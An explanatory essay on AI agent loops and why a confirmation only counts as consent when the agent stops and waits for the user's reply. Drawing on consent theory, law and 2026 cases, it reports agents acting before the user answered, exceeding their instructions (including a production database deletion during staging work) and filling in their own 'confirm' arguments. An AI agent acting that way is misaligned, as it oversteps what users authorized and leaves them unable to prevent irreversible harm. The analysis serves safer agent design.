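# Why agent confirmations must span conversational turns to count as consent

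## Agents, turns and confirmations

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, which are software that can act outside the conversation. For example, an agent with access to a traveller's airline account can cancel a flight, while a chatbot can only explain how. Agents now work in people's inboxes, file systems, calendars and shopping accounts, and they often ask the user to confirm before a drastic step, such as deleting files or sending a message.

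That question is a confirmation, meant to get the user's consent. The user, not the software, should decide whether the message goes out, and asking achieves this only if the answer can still change what happens. If the agent writes "Shall I proceed?" and deletes the files two seconds later, while the user is still reading, the user has no say in the deletion despite being asked.

As a rough rule, an agent must ask, stop, and wait for a reply. But people can validly agree to things in advance, as with a standing order at a bank, and they also say yes to things they haven't read. Dealing with these cases requires some knowledge of how an agent runs, because the software determines whether the agent waits after asking, and the screen often doesn't show this.

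### The agent loop

The model at the centre of an agent only produces output, so it can't open a file or contact an airline itself. It can emit a tool call, which is a structured request that gives the name of a tool and a value for each of its named arguments. A call to cancel a flight might contain the name "cancel_booking" and a booking number. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, picks out the request and runs it. The harness also shows text and prompts to the user and passes the replies back to the model. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, a guide for developers who build on Gemini models, states that the model doesn't execute the function and that the application is responsible for running it.

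*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness combines the user's message with standing instructions and the earlier conversation into one prompt and sends it to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call, the harness runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The model may then use what it learned to call another tool. This repeats until the model stops making tool calls and produces a message for the user, which returns control to the user.

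A turn is everything the agent does between one input from the user and the next. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and even that count can understate the number of actions, since one call may contain a whole script. In its guide to agents that operate a browser or desktop, OpenAI warns developers that a single generated script can perform many actions.

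The word "turn" also has a narrower use, and confusing the two causes trouble. The AI company Anthropic, in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, uses "turn" for one pass through the loop. Its example is a request to fix some failing tests. Claude, the company's model, runs the tests, then reads two files, then edits one and reruns the tests, then reports success. Anthropic counts this as four turns, while Bolin would count it as one because the user spoke once. GitHub's *The agent loop* likewise ties the word to a single model call in describing the Copilot agent.

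The rule "never delete anything in the same turn in which you asked" makes the agent wait for the user if "turn" has its wide sense, which covers everything the agent does between user messages. In the narrow sense, where each pass is a turn, the agent could follow the rule by asking on one pass and deleting on the next, before the user has replied, so only the wide sense is useful for discussing consent.

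### What stops the loop

The loop ends when there is no tool call left to run, regardless of what the text says. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* includes a sample reply in which Claude says it will check the weather in San Francisco and, in the same reply, emits the tool call that checks it. This is harmless for a weather lookup, but the mechanism would be the same if the text were "Shall I proceed?" and the tool call were a cancellation. The question would go to the screen and the call to the harness, and unless somebody had built in a pause, the call would run without waiting for the user's answer.

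Sometimes an agent also keeps running after it asks a question without calling a tool. In sample code from OpenAI for agents that operate a computer, the program finishes only when the model's output has no tool calls and includes a message not labeled "commentary", which marks text that doesn't end the run. If the model asks its question as commentary and calls no tool, the program queries the model again, with no new input from anyone.

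The user needs a turn boundary, a point at which the agent stops and the action cannot run until the user responds. There are two common ways to create one. The model can end its turn by asking the question without emitting a tool call, so that no action is pending and the conversation waits for the user's next message. Or the model can emit the call and the harness can hold it. Anthropic documents such a hold in its Agent SDK. When Claude requests a tool that no earlier rule has approved or refused, the SDK calls a developer-supplied function and pauses, indefinitely if necessary, until that function returns an answer. In Anthropic's example, the function prints the request in the terminal and treats any input other than "y" as a refusal.

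Anthropic distinguishes this pause from normal conversation turns, in which Claude finishes and waits for the next message. That's technically fair, since the run hasn't ended, but it makes no difference to the user, whose answer will either allow the waiting action or cancel it. Claude can even ask a question this way, through a dedicated tool whose call stays open until the user picks an option. So a question can stop the loop if Claude asks it through a call that the harness holds open.

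The pause involves a person only if the developer's code asks one. Nothing in the mechanism prevents a developer from supplying a function that returns "allow" every time without showing anyone anything. Where the model is supposed to end its own turn, the pause happens only if the model holds back the tool call. OpenAI tells developers to enforce confirmation in the application and not to rely on instructions to the model alone, because "the model's request to act is not user permission."

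### Message roles, and who actually spoke

The model receives the conversation as a list of messages, and each one carries a role. Four are standard:

- System messages hold instructions from the operator, the company or developer that deployed the agent.
- User messages hold, among other things, what the user writes.
- Assistant messages hold the model's own output, including its tool calls.
- Tool messages hold the results that tools return.

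OpenAI adds a "developer" role between system and user, and Bolin explains that the role indicates how much weight the model should give the content.

A message with the role "user" often contains something the user didn't say. Anthropic instructs developers to send tool results back in a "user" message, and Google's sample code does the same, so an airline's list of bookings reaches Claude or Gemini under the same role as the words the traveller typed. OpenAI keeps tool results separate. Its older Chat Completions interface gives them the role "tool", and its newer Responses interface makes them a separate type of item.

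Besides tool results, the user role can contain other text that no person typed. Bolin shows that Codex inserts a user-role message describing the current working directory and the user's command shell.

A user's words can also reach the model outside a user message. When a user types something while the agent is busy, Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* recommends that, on most of its models, the harness relay those words in a system message after the next tool result, so that Claude incorporates them into its current work. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, it recommends appending the words to the user message that carries the tool result, which then contains both a tool's output and a person's request.

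If an interface files tool results under "user", a message with that label doesn't prove that a person agreed to anything. A harness that allows a cancellation once a user message follows the agent's question would then accept the result of a routine lookup. Evidence that a person answered has to come from the channel they used, such as the text box or the approval button, and the harness is the part of the system that has access to that channel. OpenAI makes a similar distinction based on where text originates. Words the user typed in the prompt count as valid intent, but pasted text, emails, web pages and tool outputs never count as permission by themselves, even when the user supplied them.

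### Irreversible actions

Most of what an agent does in a turn, such as searching, reading, comparing and drafting, needs no confirmation. Confirmation is needed for irreversible actions, meaning actions whose effects the user cannot undo with the means available and an acceptable amount of effort or expense.

The last part of that definition matters because the same operation can be reversible for one person and final for another. Deleting a file is harmless if it goes to a trash folder, but serious if the command bypasses the trash and there's no other copy. Dropping a database table is an inconvenience for a company with last night's backup, but a company without one may lose its customer records permanently. Some mail services let the sender cancel an email for a few seconds, after which it can't be recalled. A card payment to a shop often comes with some route to a refund, while a transfer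 to a stranger's account may come with none. Travel cancellation charges depend on the fare, so they can differ greatly even for two seats in the same row.

A tool's name isn't enough to determine whether a call to it is irreversible. The harness or the model also needs information about the user's situation.

Agents can have reason to ask before reversible actions too. OpenAI's list of actions that an agent should confirm every time includes deleting data, sending messages on the user's behalf and confirming financial transactions, which are mostly hard to undo. But it also includes unsubscribing from notifications, which a user can usually reverse in a minute. A missing or mistimed confirmation does the most damage when the action is irreversible.

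### The Lisbon flight under three protocols

Suppose a user writes "Cancel my Lisbon flight". On the first pass through the loop, the agent calls a tool that searches the user's bookings and finds two matches, one leaving on 3 March and the other on 9 March. Each fare was €400. Cancelling either flight refunds €120, and the airline won't reinstate a cancelled booking. If the agent cancels the wrong flight, the user loses €280 and a seat they meant to keep, and still holds the booking they wanted to cancel.

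The user has asked for a cancellation but hasn't said which booking to cancel. They may well have forgotten the second booking or be unaware of how small the refund is. The agent now has the dates and the refund terms, and the user knows which trip is off, but neither has all of this information yet.

The agent can then follow one of three protocols. In one-step confirmation, the agent asks for approval and acts in the same turn, so no reply can affect the action. In cross-turn confirmation, the agent shows a preview (a statement of the exact pending action and its effects), stops, and acts only after the user approves it in a later reply. With standing consent, the user has already permitted a class of actions through a setting, a flag, a rule or a signed mandate, and the agent takes actions in that class without asking again. For the Lisbon case, suppose the standing consent is a setting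 that lets the agent cancel bookings on request without further questions.

| Protocol | Who speaks, and in what order | When the cancellation runs | What the user can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step confirmation | The user makes the request. The agent asks "Shall I cancel the flight on 3 March?" and sends the cancellation in the same turn. | Before the user replies | Nothing about this cancellation; a reply can affect only what the agent does afterwards |
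| Cross-turn confirmation | The user makes the request. The agent shows the flight, the date and the refund, and stops. The user replies. | After a reply that approves it | The choice of flight, and whether to cancel at all |
| Standing consent | The user switches on the setting, perhaps weeks earlier, and later makes the request. The agent acts and reports. | As soon as the agent has picked a booking | The setting and the wording of the request, until the agent acts |

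One-step and cross-turn confirmation can display the same sentence, so a screenshot taken at that moment wouldn't distinguish them. The harness's log shows the difference because it records whether the tool call ran before or after the user answered.

Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that four relied on prompts to the user at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required explicit approval for every action that fell under a permissions policy, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant that approval in advance. Claude and Codex prompted the user by default but also appeared to use AI reviewers that check actions automatically. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, controls a remote browser for which Michael and Roesner could not set any permissions.

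## What a reply must satisfy to be consent

When an agent stops and waits for an answer, the reply it gets is not always consent. A user can approve a cancellation without knowing which flight it concerns, or say no after the airline has already processed it. Doctors, philosophers and lawmakers debated what makes a "yes" count as consent long before agents existed, and their conditions largely determine the order of the preview, the reply and the action.

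### What makes a yes count

The most developed account of consent comes from medicine, where the same incision can be treatment or assault depending on whether the patient gave permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else's doing something to them "under a certain description". For example, the traveller with two Lisbon bookings may agree to cancel "the trip on 9 March, for a refund" without agreeing to cancel the trip on 3 March, or to give up €280 of a €400 fare, even though the agent would call the same tool in each case.

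The encyclopedia adds that consent makes an intervention legitimate only if the person is informed, acts voluntarily and has the capacity to decide. If we take the user's capacity for granted, a reply to an agent has to meet four conditions:

- Somebody has told the user what will happen.
- The user understands it.
- The user can refuse.
- The user gives some sign of agreement.

Understanding is the hardest of these to define. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, distinguish understanding that you are authorizing something from understanding what you are authorizing. Users of agents can fail at either. Someone who types "ok" under a long plan may only mean "I've read this, go on", without realizing that the agent will take it as permission. Another user who presses "Approve" beneath a command they can't read knows that they're authorizing something, but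 not what it is.

Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish two senses of informed consent. One is autonomous authorization, in which a person intentionally gives permission, with substantial understanding and without being controlled by others. The other is effective consent, which satisfies an institution's rules, as a signed form does in a hospital. A harness can easily check for effective consent, since its rule may be simply that someone pressed the button, but it can't check for autonomous authorization. A log full of approvals may therefore include no autonomous authorizations.

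Philosophers disagree about how much understanding consent requires. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when the person doesn't understand everything the other party should disclose. Some hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, in which case a user who ignores a clear preview and approves anyway has consented. Anyone who equates consent with autonomous authorization has to deny this. But even a fair opportunity to understand requires a preview before the approval.

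Bioethicists worry that threats, pressure from the doctor and offers too tempting to think clearly about can make it hard for patients to refuse. An agent's user typically faces none of these, but the agent may already have acted by the time the user replies. If the airline has processed the cancellation, the user's "no" comes too late to be a refusal.

### Whether consent needs a sign

Suppose a traveller has decided to drop the 3 March trip but has told nobody. Their agent notices a calendar clash and cancels the booking. Did the traveller consent?

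Alexander (2014) argues in *The Ontology of Consent* that consent is a state of mind, the waiving of one's objection to an act, and that a sign is evidence of consent and not part of it. The traveller may therefore well have consented, although anyone who acts without that evidence can still be culpable. Dougherty (2019) argues instead, in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, that morally valid consent always requires public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high the behaviour must be communication. On this view there was no consent, because the traveller did nothing in public.

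Intuitions about such cases differ, and Dougherty doubts that inventing more of them will help. In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger asks what consent is for. She imagines a world without consent, in which surgery is permissible if and only if the patient stably and autonomously desires it. Arnold asks Beth to perform an operation that would probably improve his life. Beth can't read Arnold's mind, and he may be wrong about his own desires, so she would risk wronging him badly by operating. If she is conscientious, she might well decline. Consent solves this problem by letting Arnold take on the risk himself. Bolinger argues that to do this, consent must come before the act and be observable by other people. Communicating consent is therefore normally enough, even if the intention behind it is missing.

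The company that runs an agent is in Beth's position, because its software can register typed words and button presses but not private decisions. *Informed Consent*, an entry on encyclopedia.com, follows the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress in listing deciding in favour of a plan and authorizing it as separate elements. Even if a user has already decided in favour of a plan, the agent has to wait until the user authorizes it.

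Even if Alexander is right, the result is much the same in practice, because without a sign the agent has no good evidence of consent. Alexander also accepts that consent depends on what the person knows about the act, and it's hard to see how a traveller who has never heard of the €120 refund could have silently waived their objection to it.

### Why the reply has to come in between

With these conditions in hand, the argument for a turn boundary is short:

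1. A user consents to an action under a description, so the user must have the description before agreeing to it.
2. Suppose the agent learns something material about the action during its turn, such as which booking it would cancel or how small the refund is. The user first learns this from the agent's preview.
3. The user's agreement to the action, so described, must therefore come after the preview.
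4. The agreement must be a sign from the user. Text that the model writes, a result that a tool returns and a timer that runs out are not signs from the user.
5. Permission has to come before the action it permits, because afterwards there is nothing left to refuse.
6. So something from the user must arrive after the preview and before the action. An agent that cannot act until it arrives has stopped at a turn boundary.

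Nothing here requires a typed message. A button that releases a held tool call works just as well, provided that a person presses it.

People often approve of an action afterwards, but a refusal at that point would come too late to prevent it. The traveller may look at the cancelled booking and write "fine, I'd have said yes". That reply has some value and may settle any quarrel about the money, but the flight would be cancelled even if the traveller had written "no, the other one".

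An agent that has handled a user's travel for two years and predicts the user's answers correctly 99 times out of 100 should still ask before taking a consequential action. Its prediction is an estimate of what the user would decide, and the user may have reasons that don't appear in two years of bookings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar puzzle about patients who refuse treatments that a highly reliable algorithm predicts they would be glad to have had. Most people still think the refusal stands. For a trivial action, a prediction is enough. The encyclopedia notes that people rarely demand full consent procedures for a routine blood draw, and that the need for robust consent grows with the risk and impact of the action.

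The argument establishes only that a reply is necessary for consent, and only when the agent has something material to tell the user. A user can reply on time without having read the preview. If the user already knew everything relevant, the argument's second step does not apply, and the best objections start from this case.

### Silence and slips in the law

Data protection law and contract law both contain rules about what software may infer from a person's clicks. Lawmakers did not write these rules to govern AI agents in general, but they had faced some of the same problems.

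The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Recital 32, part of the explanatory preamble, states: "Silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent." In a summary of the rules, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) tells organisations to give clear information before the person consents. An earlier opinion by EU regulators said consent should come before the processing, according to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Opines on Consent Requirements*, a law firm's digest. Together, these sources support the order that the argument above requires: information, then agreement, then the act.

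The leading case on boxes and clicks is *Planet49* (2019), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Planet49 ran an online lottery in 2013. Its entry page had a pre-ticked box for accepting cookies that tracked entrants' browsing for advertisers, and entrants had to untick it to refuse. The Court held that this was not valid consent, partly because when a user leaves a ticked box alone, nobody can tell whether they agreed, read the text, or even noticed the box.

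Planet49 also argued that users had shown their agreement by pressing the button to enter the lottery. The Court rejected this because consent must relate specifically to the processing in question, and one can't infer it from a wish to do something else. An agent makes a similar inference when it treats "Cancel my Lisbon flight" as agreement to whatever the cancellation turns out to involve. But the judgment is about cookies, and neither it nor the GDPR's definition of consent determines when an agent may cancel a flight or delete a folder.

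Contract law deals more with slips. Under Article 11(2) of the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000, an online business must give customers effective means to identify and correct input errors before they place an order. Article 10 requires the business to explain those means in advance. Businesses dealing with each other can agree to drop both requirements, and neither applies to contracts that the parties conclude entirely by email or similar individual messages. An ordinary web shop, though, must give the customer a chance to check and fix the order before it goes through.

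United States law has a similar effect, but it works by letting people undo some mistaken transactions. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that states adopt as their own, and Arizona's version of section 10 is the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*. It covers an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent", which here means any program that transacts without a person reviewing each step. If the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, the individual can escape its effects by reporting the mistake promptly and returning or destroying whatever they received, provided they haven't benefited from it. A buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100 may therefore get out of the order if the seller's site took it immediately, but not on this ground if the site first showed a confirmation screen with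 the quantity on it. The Act doesn't require sellers to provide that screen, but their sales are less secure without it.

Section 10 probably doesn't protect the Lisbon traveller, because it covers slips people make with *another* party's software. If the traveller's own agent picks the wrong booking, the traveller has typed nothing wrong, and the airline's website may have given the agent every opportunity to correct the mistake. Section 14 of the same Act allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. The law can thus bind people to deals they never saw. This is defensible, since somebody has to bear the loss and the airline did nothing wrong. But it means a transaction can be legally valid without the user having consented in any sense a philosopher would recognise, and users can't rely on contract law to make their agents ask.

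### "I already asked for it"

The most natural objection to requiring confirmation is that the user has already given the instruction. If they wrote "Cancel my Lisbon flight", the agent shouldn't need to ask whether they meant it.

A user's first request can sometimes count as consent without a further confirmation. If a user writes, "Cancel my Lisbon flight on 3 March. I know I only get €120 back," the user has described the action and agreed to it before the agent acts. This satisfies every step of the argument, because the user's message comes between the knowledge and the act. Asking again might catch a typing error, which is a good reason to ask and the one behind the e-Commerce Directive, but it wouldn't add any missing consent.

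The original request leaves open which booking the agent should cancel. Other requests fix the target but leave the price open ("rebook me on the next flight"), or leave the scope open ("clean up the old files"). In these cases the user has consented to something, but the request doesn't fully specify the action, so the agent decides the rest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that users care about both what an agent may do and what they actually asked for, and it recommends that permission systems separate the two.

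How often this goes wrong depends heavily on how much the request leaves out. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 routine jobs, such as restarting services and deleting old files. Some requests named the target. Others pointed to a ticket or range of tickets in a work-tracking system and left the agent to work out which objects were meant. The table gives the share of requests that led each agent to propose at least one action outside the permitted scope.

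| What the request gave the agent | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target by name | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| A single ticket | 6% | 44% | 22% |
| A range of tickets | 38% | 63% | 34% |
| A range of tickets, without the word "my" | 31% | 75% | 31% |

Each cell covers only 32 requests, but the first row clearly differs from the last two. In one job, the user asked the agent to delete stale files for a range of tickets, and the agent proposed deleting files that belonged to a colleague. The benchmark's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request hadn't mentioned ownership. This was typical, as 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned.

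Treating a request as consent is a problem when the user hasn't stated its limits, and it would be a bit unfair to blame agents for breaking rules nobody had told them. A more capable model can't find limits that aren't in the request, and Yang and colleagues found that stronger models weren't reliably better at catching out-of-scope actions. When they added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 reruns. However, they wrote those sentences from the answer key, and real users often won't think to say "only my own files". Many users would notice a colleague's name in a list of files about to be deleted, which is a reason to show them the list.

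Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, separated the ways a request can be vague. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 operations tasks (2,208 prompts), basing the tasks on documented incidents and tool behaviour. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how uniquely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared production system. Across five combinations of agent and model, 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which the agent acted crossed at least one boundary. An unclear target was the main cause of actions on the wrong object. Signs that a mistake would be far-reaching did little to stop the agents from acting.

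The experiment shows that agents fill gaps in their instructions by guessing when nothing makes them stop, but these rates don't describe everyday use, since most of the prompts were deliberately vague and Ji and colleagues had switched confirmations off. Ji and colleagues also describe the 2026 PocketOS incident, in which an agent was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It deleted the company's production database along with backups, disrupting the car-rental firms that relied on it. The user's request for work on staging was not consent to delete the production database.

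An agent doesn't have to ask about every gap. *MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phones, distinguishes missing details from new operations. An agent may take an address from a booking confirmation to complete a calendar entry, because it's only filling in a missing parameter. If the same confirmation contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to a stranger, that is a new operation the user hasn't authorized. Similarly, "do what Ella tells you" doesn't authorize a transfer to Ella's account.

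That line is right about new operations but too permissive about parameters. In the Lisbon case, the missing parameter is the flight. Whether the agent may fill a gap depends more on whether the user would care how it's filled than on the gap's grammatical type. Medical law's reasonable person standard, which requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent, is a usable test for this. A reasonable traveller cares which trip the agent cancels, but not which of the airline's forms it uses.

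People may also object to an overstep that does them no harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, and counts even an unrequested reaction on the user's own pull request (a proposed code change) as going beyond the assignment. That may be right, but the user can remove a reaction in a second, and stopping to ask about it would be a greater nuisance than the reaction.

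### Consent that is implied or given in advance

The other serious objection is that people often consent without anyone asking them. When a nurse approaches with a syringe, the patient may hold out an arm without either of them speaking. Even philosophers who dislike loose talk of implied consent usually accept this as actual consent.

Holding out an arm works as consent because the patient can see the needle, both sides know what the gesture means, and there's time to pull the arm away. A user who says nothing for thirty seconds after a preview appears may be thinking, or may have left the room. Dougherty considers silence too ambiguous to count as consent even when the person is present, and it's no clearer when they may be absent. A user's behaviour can still imply consent when it has only one plausible meaning, as when somebody drags a file into a folder labelled "delete tonight".

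Doctors also rely on presumed consent when they treat an unconscious patient in the way most people would want. They are guessing what the patient would have said, which is excusable because nobody can ask in time. An agent rarely has this excuse, since it can nearly always ask the user.

Consent in advance is a much stronger counterexample. Since 2018, US federal rules have allowed people who give blood in a medical trial to authorize its use in any future trial, without being asked each time. Recital 32 of the GDPR lists choosing technical settings among the ways to consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that bioethicists usually disapprove of giving a doctor *carte blanche*, but it describes waivers that a patient can take back, such as "decide for me unless I ask to resume control", as fairly easy to accept.

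So it's false that every irreversible action needs a fresh reply. What the argument for a turn boundary really requires is that the user's sign come after the user knows what matters about the action and before the action runs. If the user knew it last month, the sign can be a month old. But a permission given that early has to satisfy some conditions:

- The user took an active step to grant it, knowing what kinds of action it covers and what they can cost. A default that the user never changed is no better than a pre-ticked box.
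- The pending action belongs to the class that the user had in mind.
- The agent hasn't since discovered anything that would give a reasonable user second thoughts.
- The user can withdraw the permission, and the withdrawal takes effect before the next action.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses software that acts inside people's online accounts, similarly holds that authorization should be explicit, granular, task-specific and revocable, so that permission for one job doesn't extend to others. Revocation may be hard to deliver. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one high-level task can set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services and other agents, and some of those agents may carry on after the user has changed their mind.

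The Lisbon traveller's setting, which lets the agent cancel bookings on request, doesn't meet these conditions for either flight. It establishes that the agent may cancel something, but not which of the two trips the user meant. A more specific permission could meet the conditions: "If I give you the date of a booking, cancel it without asking, as long as I get at least half the fare back." If the user gave the date of a €400 flight, the agent could cancel it immediately for a €240 refund, but would have to ask first if the refund were only €120.

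*Delegation Rights* would require separate confirmation for high-risk actions, including irreversible transfers and the deletion of important data, even where the delegation is valid. This is a sensible default, because people who grant broad permissions rarely foresee the worst thing those permissions cover, but it goes too far as a strict rule. Nobody thinks a bank should call a customer about each monthly payment under a standing order, even though there is often no practical way to get the money back. The customer has already fixed the payee, amount and date, and would learn nothing new from the call.

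## Asking and acting in one step

An agent that reads "Cancel my Lisbon flight" and finds two bookings needs to ask which one to cancel. But in 2026, users of several agents reported that the agent had asked them a question and then gone ahead without their answer. Sometimes the model acted without waiting, sometimes a timer ran out, and sometimes the model wrote an approval itself and mistook it for the user's. Tools that let the model fill in its own confirmation create a similar problem.

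These failures look much alike to the user, because in each case the agent has asked for confirmation and already done the work. But they have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

### A question and a tool call in the same output

A tool call that the model emits alongside a question runs at once unless something holds it.

A 2026 post on Google's developer forum, *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, reports this in Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent, running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent proposed a change to the user's code, asked whether to go ahead, and immediately called the tool that replaces a file's content. According to the post, this let the agent modify code while the user was still reading the proposal or typing a response. The user's screenshot of the model's reasoning trace included the words "Awaiting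 User Confirmation", but the agent made an edit anyway.

Those words were only text from the model, though they look like a status display. If the harness had been waiting for the user, the edit couldn't have run.

When the user complained, the model replied that it had put its explanation and its action in one message, and that the system executes tool calls as soon as the model generates them. This fits how agent loops generally work and may well be right, but the model's reply is weak evidence about the cause. The model was producing a plausible explanation after the event for an annoyed user, and language models can fluently admit to almost any mistake, whether or not they made it. A harness log would show what ran and when, but the post includes only screenshots and pasted text. The user's observation that the edit came before any reply is better evidence than the model's explanation.

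In the Lisbon case, the traveller would read the question about 3 March, remember that this is the trip they want to keep, and say no, but the agent would already have cancelled the trip.

It's hard to say how often agents ask and act in one step, but at least one popular test of tool use gives developers a reason not to discourage it. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) examined the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which models operate simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel site. The benchmark's user is a script that never answers a proposal. A model that asks for permission and waits makes no tool call in that turn, so it fails the turn if the answer key contains one. In the base category, 322 of the 734 turns in the answer key include at least one destructive call, such as deleting a file or cancelling a flight, and no confirmation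 comes before any of them. In earlier work, Kovalenko and Redchych had trained a model to confirm before destructive calls, which lowered its score on the benchmark by about 1.5 points.

They then added a scripted user who does answer proposals. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than 6 with every such call confirmed. The user's answers raised some models' scores by up to four points, but the gains came from clarifying questions, not from requests for permission. In a separate test, Kovalenko and Redchych labelled the destructive tools as destructive in the descriptions the models read, and found no measurable change in any of eight models.

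Most of the unconfirmed calls behind the figure of 6 in 712 probably weren't against anyone's wishes, because the scripted user had asked for these deletions and bookings, and a sufficiently complete request is already consent. The result does show that the models almost never ask permission unprompted, even when someone is there to give it. A more worrying result is that the top-ranked model lost 14.5 points once the scoring counted destructive calls that the user hadn't requested.

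### A confirmation that the model fills in

Developers who have seen an agent act before the user has agreed often add a safeguard to the tool itself. For example, a cancellation tool might run only if the call includes the argument "confirm=true". But the model supplies every argument in a tool call, so it can include this one without asking the user.

Splitting the tool into one that previews the cancellation and one that commits it has the same weakness. If the agent can call both in the same turn, the traveller sees the preview and the result together. An instruction to "always preview first" doesn't help, because the agent can follow it and still cancel without waiting for the traveller's reply.

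The software discord-mcp, which lets agents manage communities on the chat platform Discord, uses a more careful version of the idea. For roughly 70 tools, from adding a reaction to banning a member, the operator must have started the software with "dry run" mode turned off, and the agent must include the argument "__confirm:true" in the call. If either condition isn't met, the tool does nothing and returns an error with a preview of the call.

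discord-mcp's *Confirmation*, the documentation page for this check, compares it to a two-key missile launch. The comparison flatters the design a little. In a launch, two people turn their keys when they are about to fire. Here, the operator turns one key at start-up and leaves it in the lock. After that only the agent's key matters, and the error message includes instructions for turning it.

The operator's switch adds some protection. Dry-run mode is on by default, and only the exact word "false" turns it off, so a misspelt setting leaves it on. Someone trying out the software for the first time won't ban many of their members by accident. The agent also can't turn dry-run mode off by filling in an argument.

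But setting the switch isn't consent to any particular action, because the operator sets it before the agent has proposed one. At best it's standing consent to the whole set of tools, which is very broad because the set includes both reactions and bans. The operator also may not be the user. If a company runs the agent for its customers, a customer whose messages the agent deletes may never have heard of the switch.

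The documentation defends the agent's argument by saying that without it there would be "no per-call review", but the agent is reviewing its own call. This review can still be useful, since the error sends the model through the loop again, where it may detect that it named the wrong channel. However, the preview offers little help because it contains only the arguments that the agent supplied. It doesn't describe their effects, because the check never inspects what the tool does.

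Suppose the airline's cancellation tool worked this way, and the company running the agent had enabled real execution months ago. The agent requests a cancellation of the 3 March booking and receives a preview that shows the booking number but not the €120 refund. It repeats the call with the confirmation set to true, and the airline cancels the booking, all within a few seconds. The log contains a preview, a confirmation and a cancellation in the right order, and anyone who reads it later could easily mistake "confirm: true" for the traveller's answer.

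The "mcp" in discord-mcp stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The protocol has a feature called elicitation, which lets a tool's server ask the human a question in the middle of a call. Some client programs don't support elicitation, and for those discord-mcp falls back on an argument the agent supplies itself. The same tool with the same settings might therefore consult a person in one program but not in another.

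### Silence as an answer

An agent that asks through a held-open tool call avoids both of these problems, as long as the harness keeps the call open until the user answers. In the summer of 2026, AskUserQuestion, the multiple-choice question tool in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, started proceeding on its own if the user hadn't responded within 60 seconds.

Anthropic didn't announce the change. nocode.tech, a site that covered the episode, found no mention of the change among the 30 changelog entries for version 2.1.198 or the 24 for the next release. A user named Aleksey Nogin filed a public complaint on 2 July.

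The timer didn't apply when Claude Code asked for permission to use a tool or for approval of a plan. For many users, this protected the most dangerous decisions. But some people switch off permission prompts so that the agent can work unattended. As nocode.tech points out, the question was the only remaining check for these users.

Thariq, the Anthropic developer who had built the tool and made the change, apologised on the forum Hacker News. The timer was meant to help users who had complained that a question could unexpectedly block a long job. One person in the discussion had left a project to run for hours and come back to find that Claude had stopped early on to ask something. Thariq conceded that the timer should have been optional and listed in the changelog. Thariq also wrote, "I did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate", but acknowledged that some users had come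 to treat it as one.

A tool's designer can't know in advance whether a question will act as a safety gate, because that depends on what the agent will do with the answer. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight might ask, "Which flight, 3 March or 9 March?", which looks like a request for clarification. If the traveller has a setting that lets the agent cancel bookings on request, no permission prompt will follow, and their choice of date is the only thing that can stop the agent from cancelling the wrong trip.

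Anthropic soon changed the default back, so that questions wait unless the user opts into a timeout. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting for waiting for Claude Code responses*, explains that when the time runs out, Claude Code takes whichever option is selected in the dialog. The setting works only in a user's own configuration file, so a shared project can't turn it on for its contributors.

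A user who switches this on has given a kind of standing consent, agreeing in advance to whatever answers are selected for questions nobody has asked yet. That may be fine for naming a variable, but it doesn't meet the conditions for consent to cancelling a flight, because the user can't know what they're agreeing to.

Anthropic has since blocked some less visible ways of getting the same result. According to its November 2026 changelog (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Code now refuses an answer from a surrounding program if that program used an undocumented field to set a question timeout. In the cloud sessions of Cowork, another Anthropic product, a developer's script can no longer replace the user's answer before Claude reads it. The same changelog lists a new setting that refuses any tool call that would have waited for permission and lets the agent carry on with other work. This treats an absent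 user as having said no. The job may end up incomplete, but the agent won't do something like cancel a flight while waiting for the user's permission.

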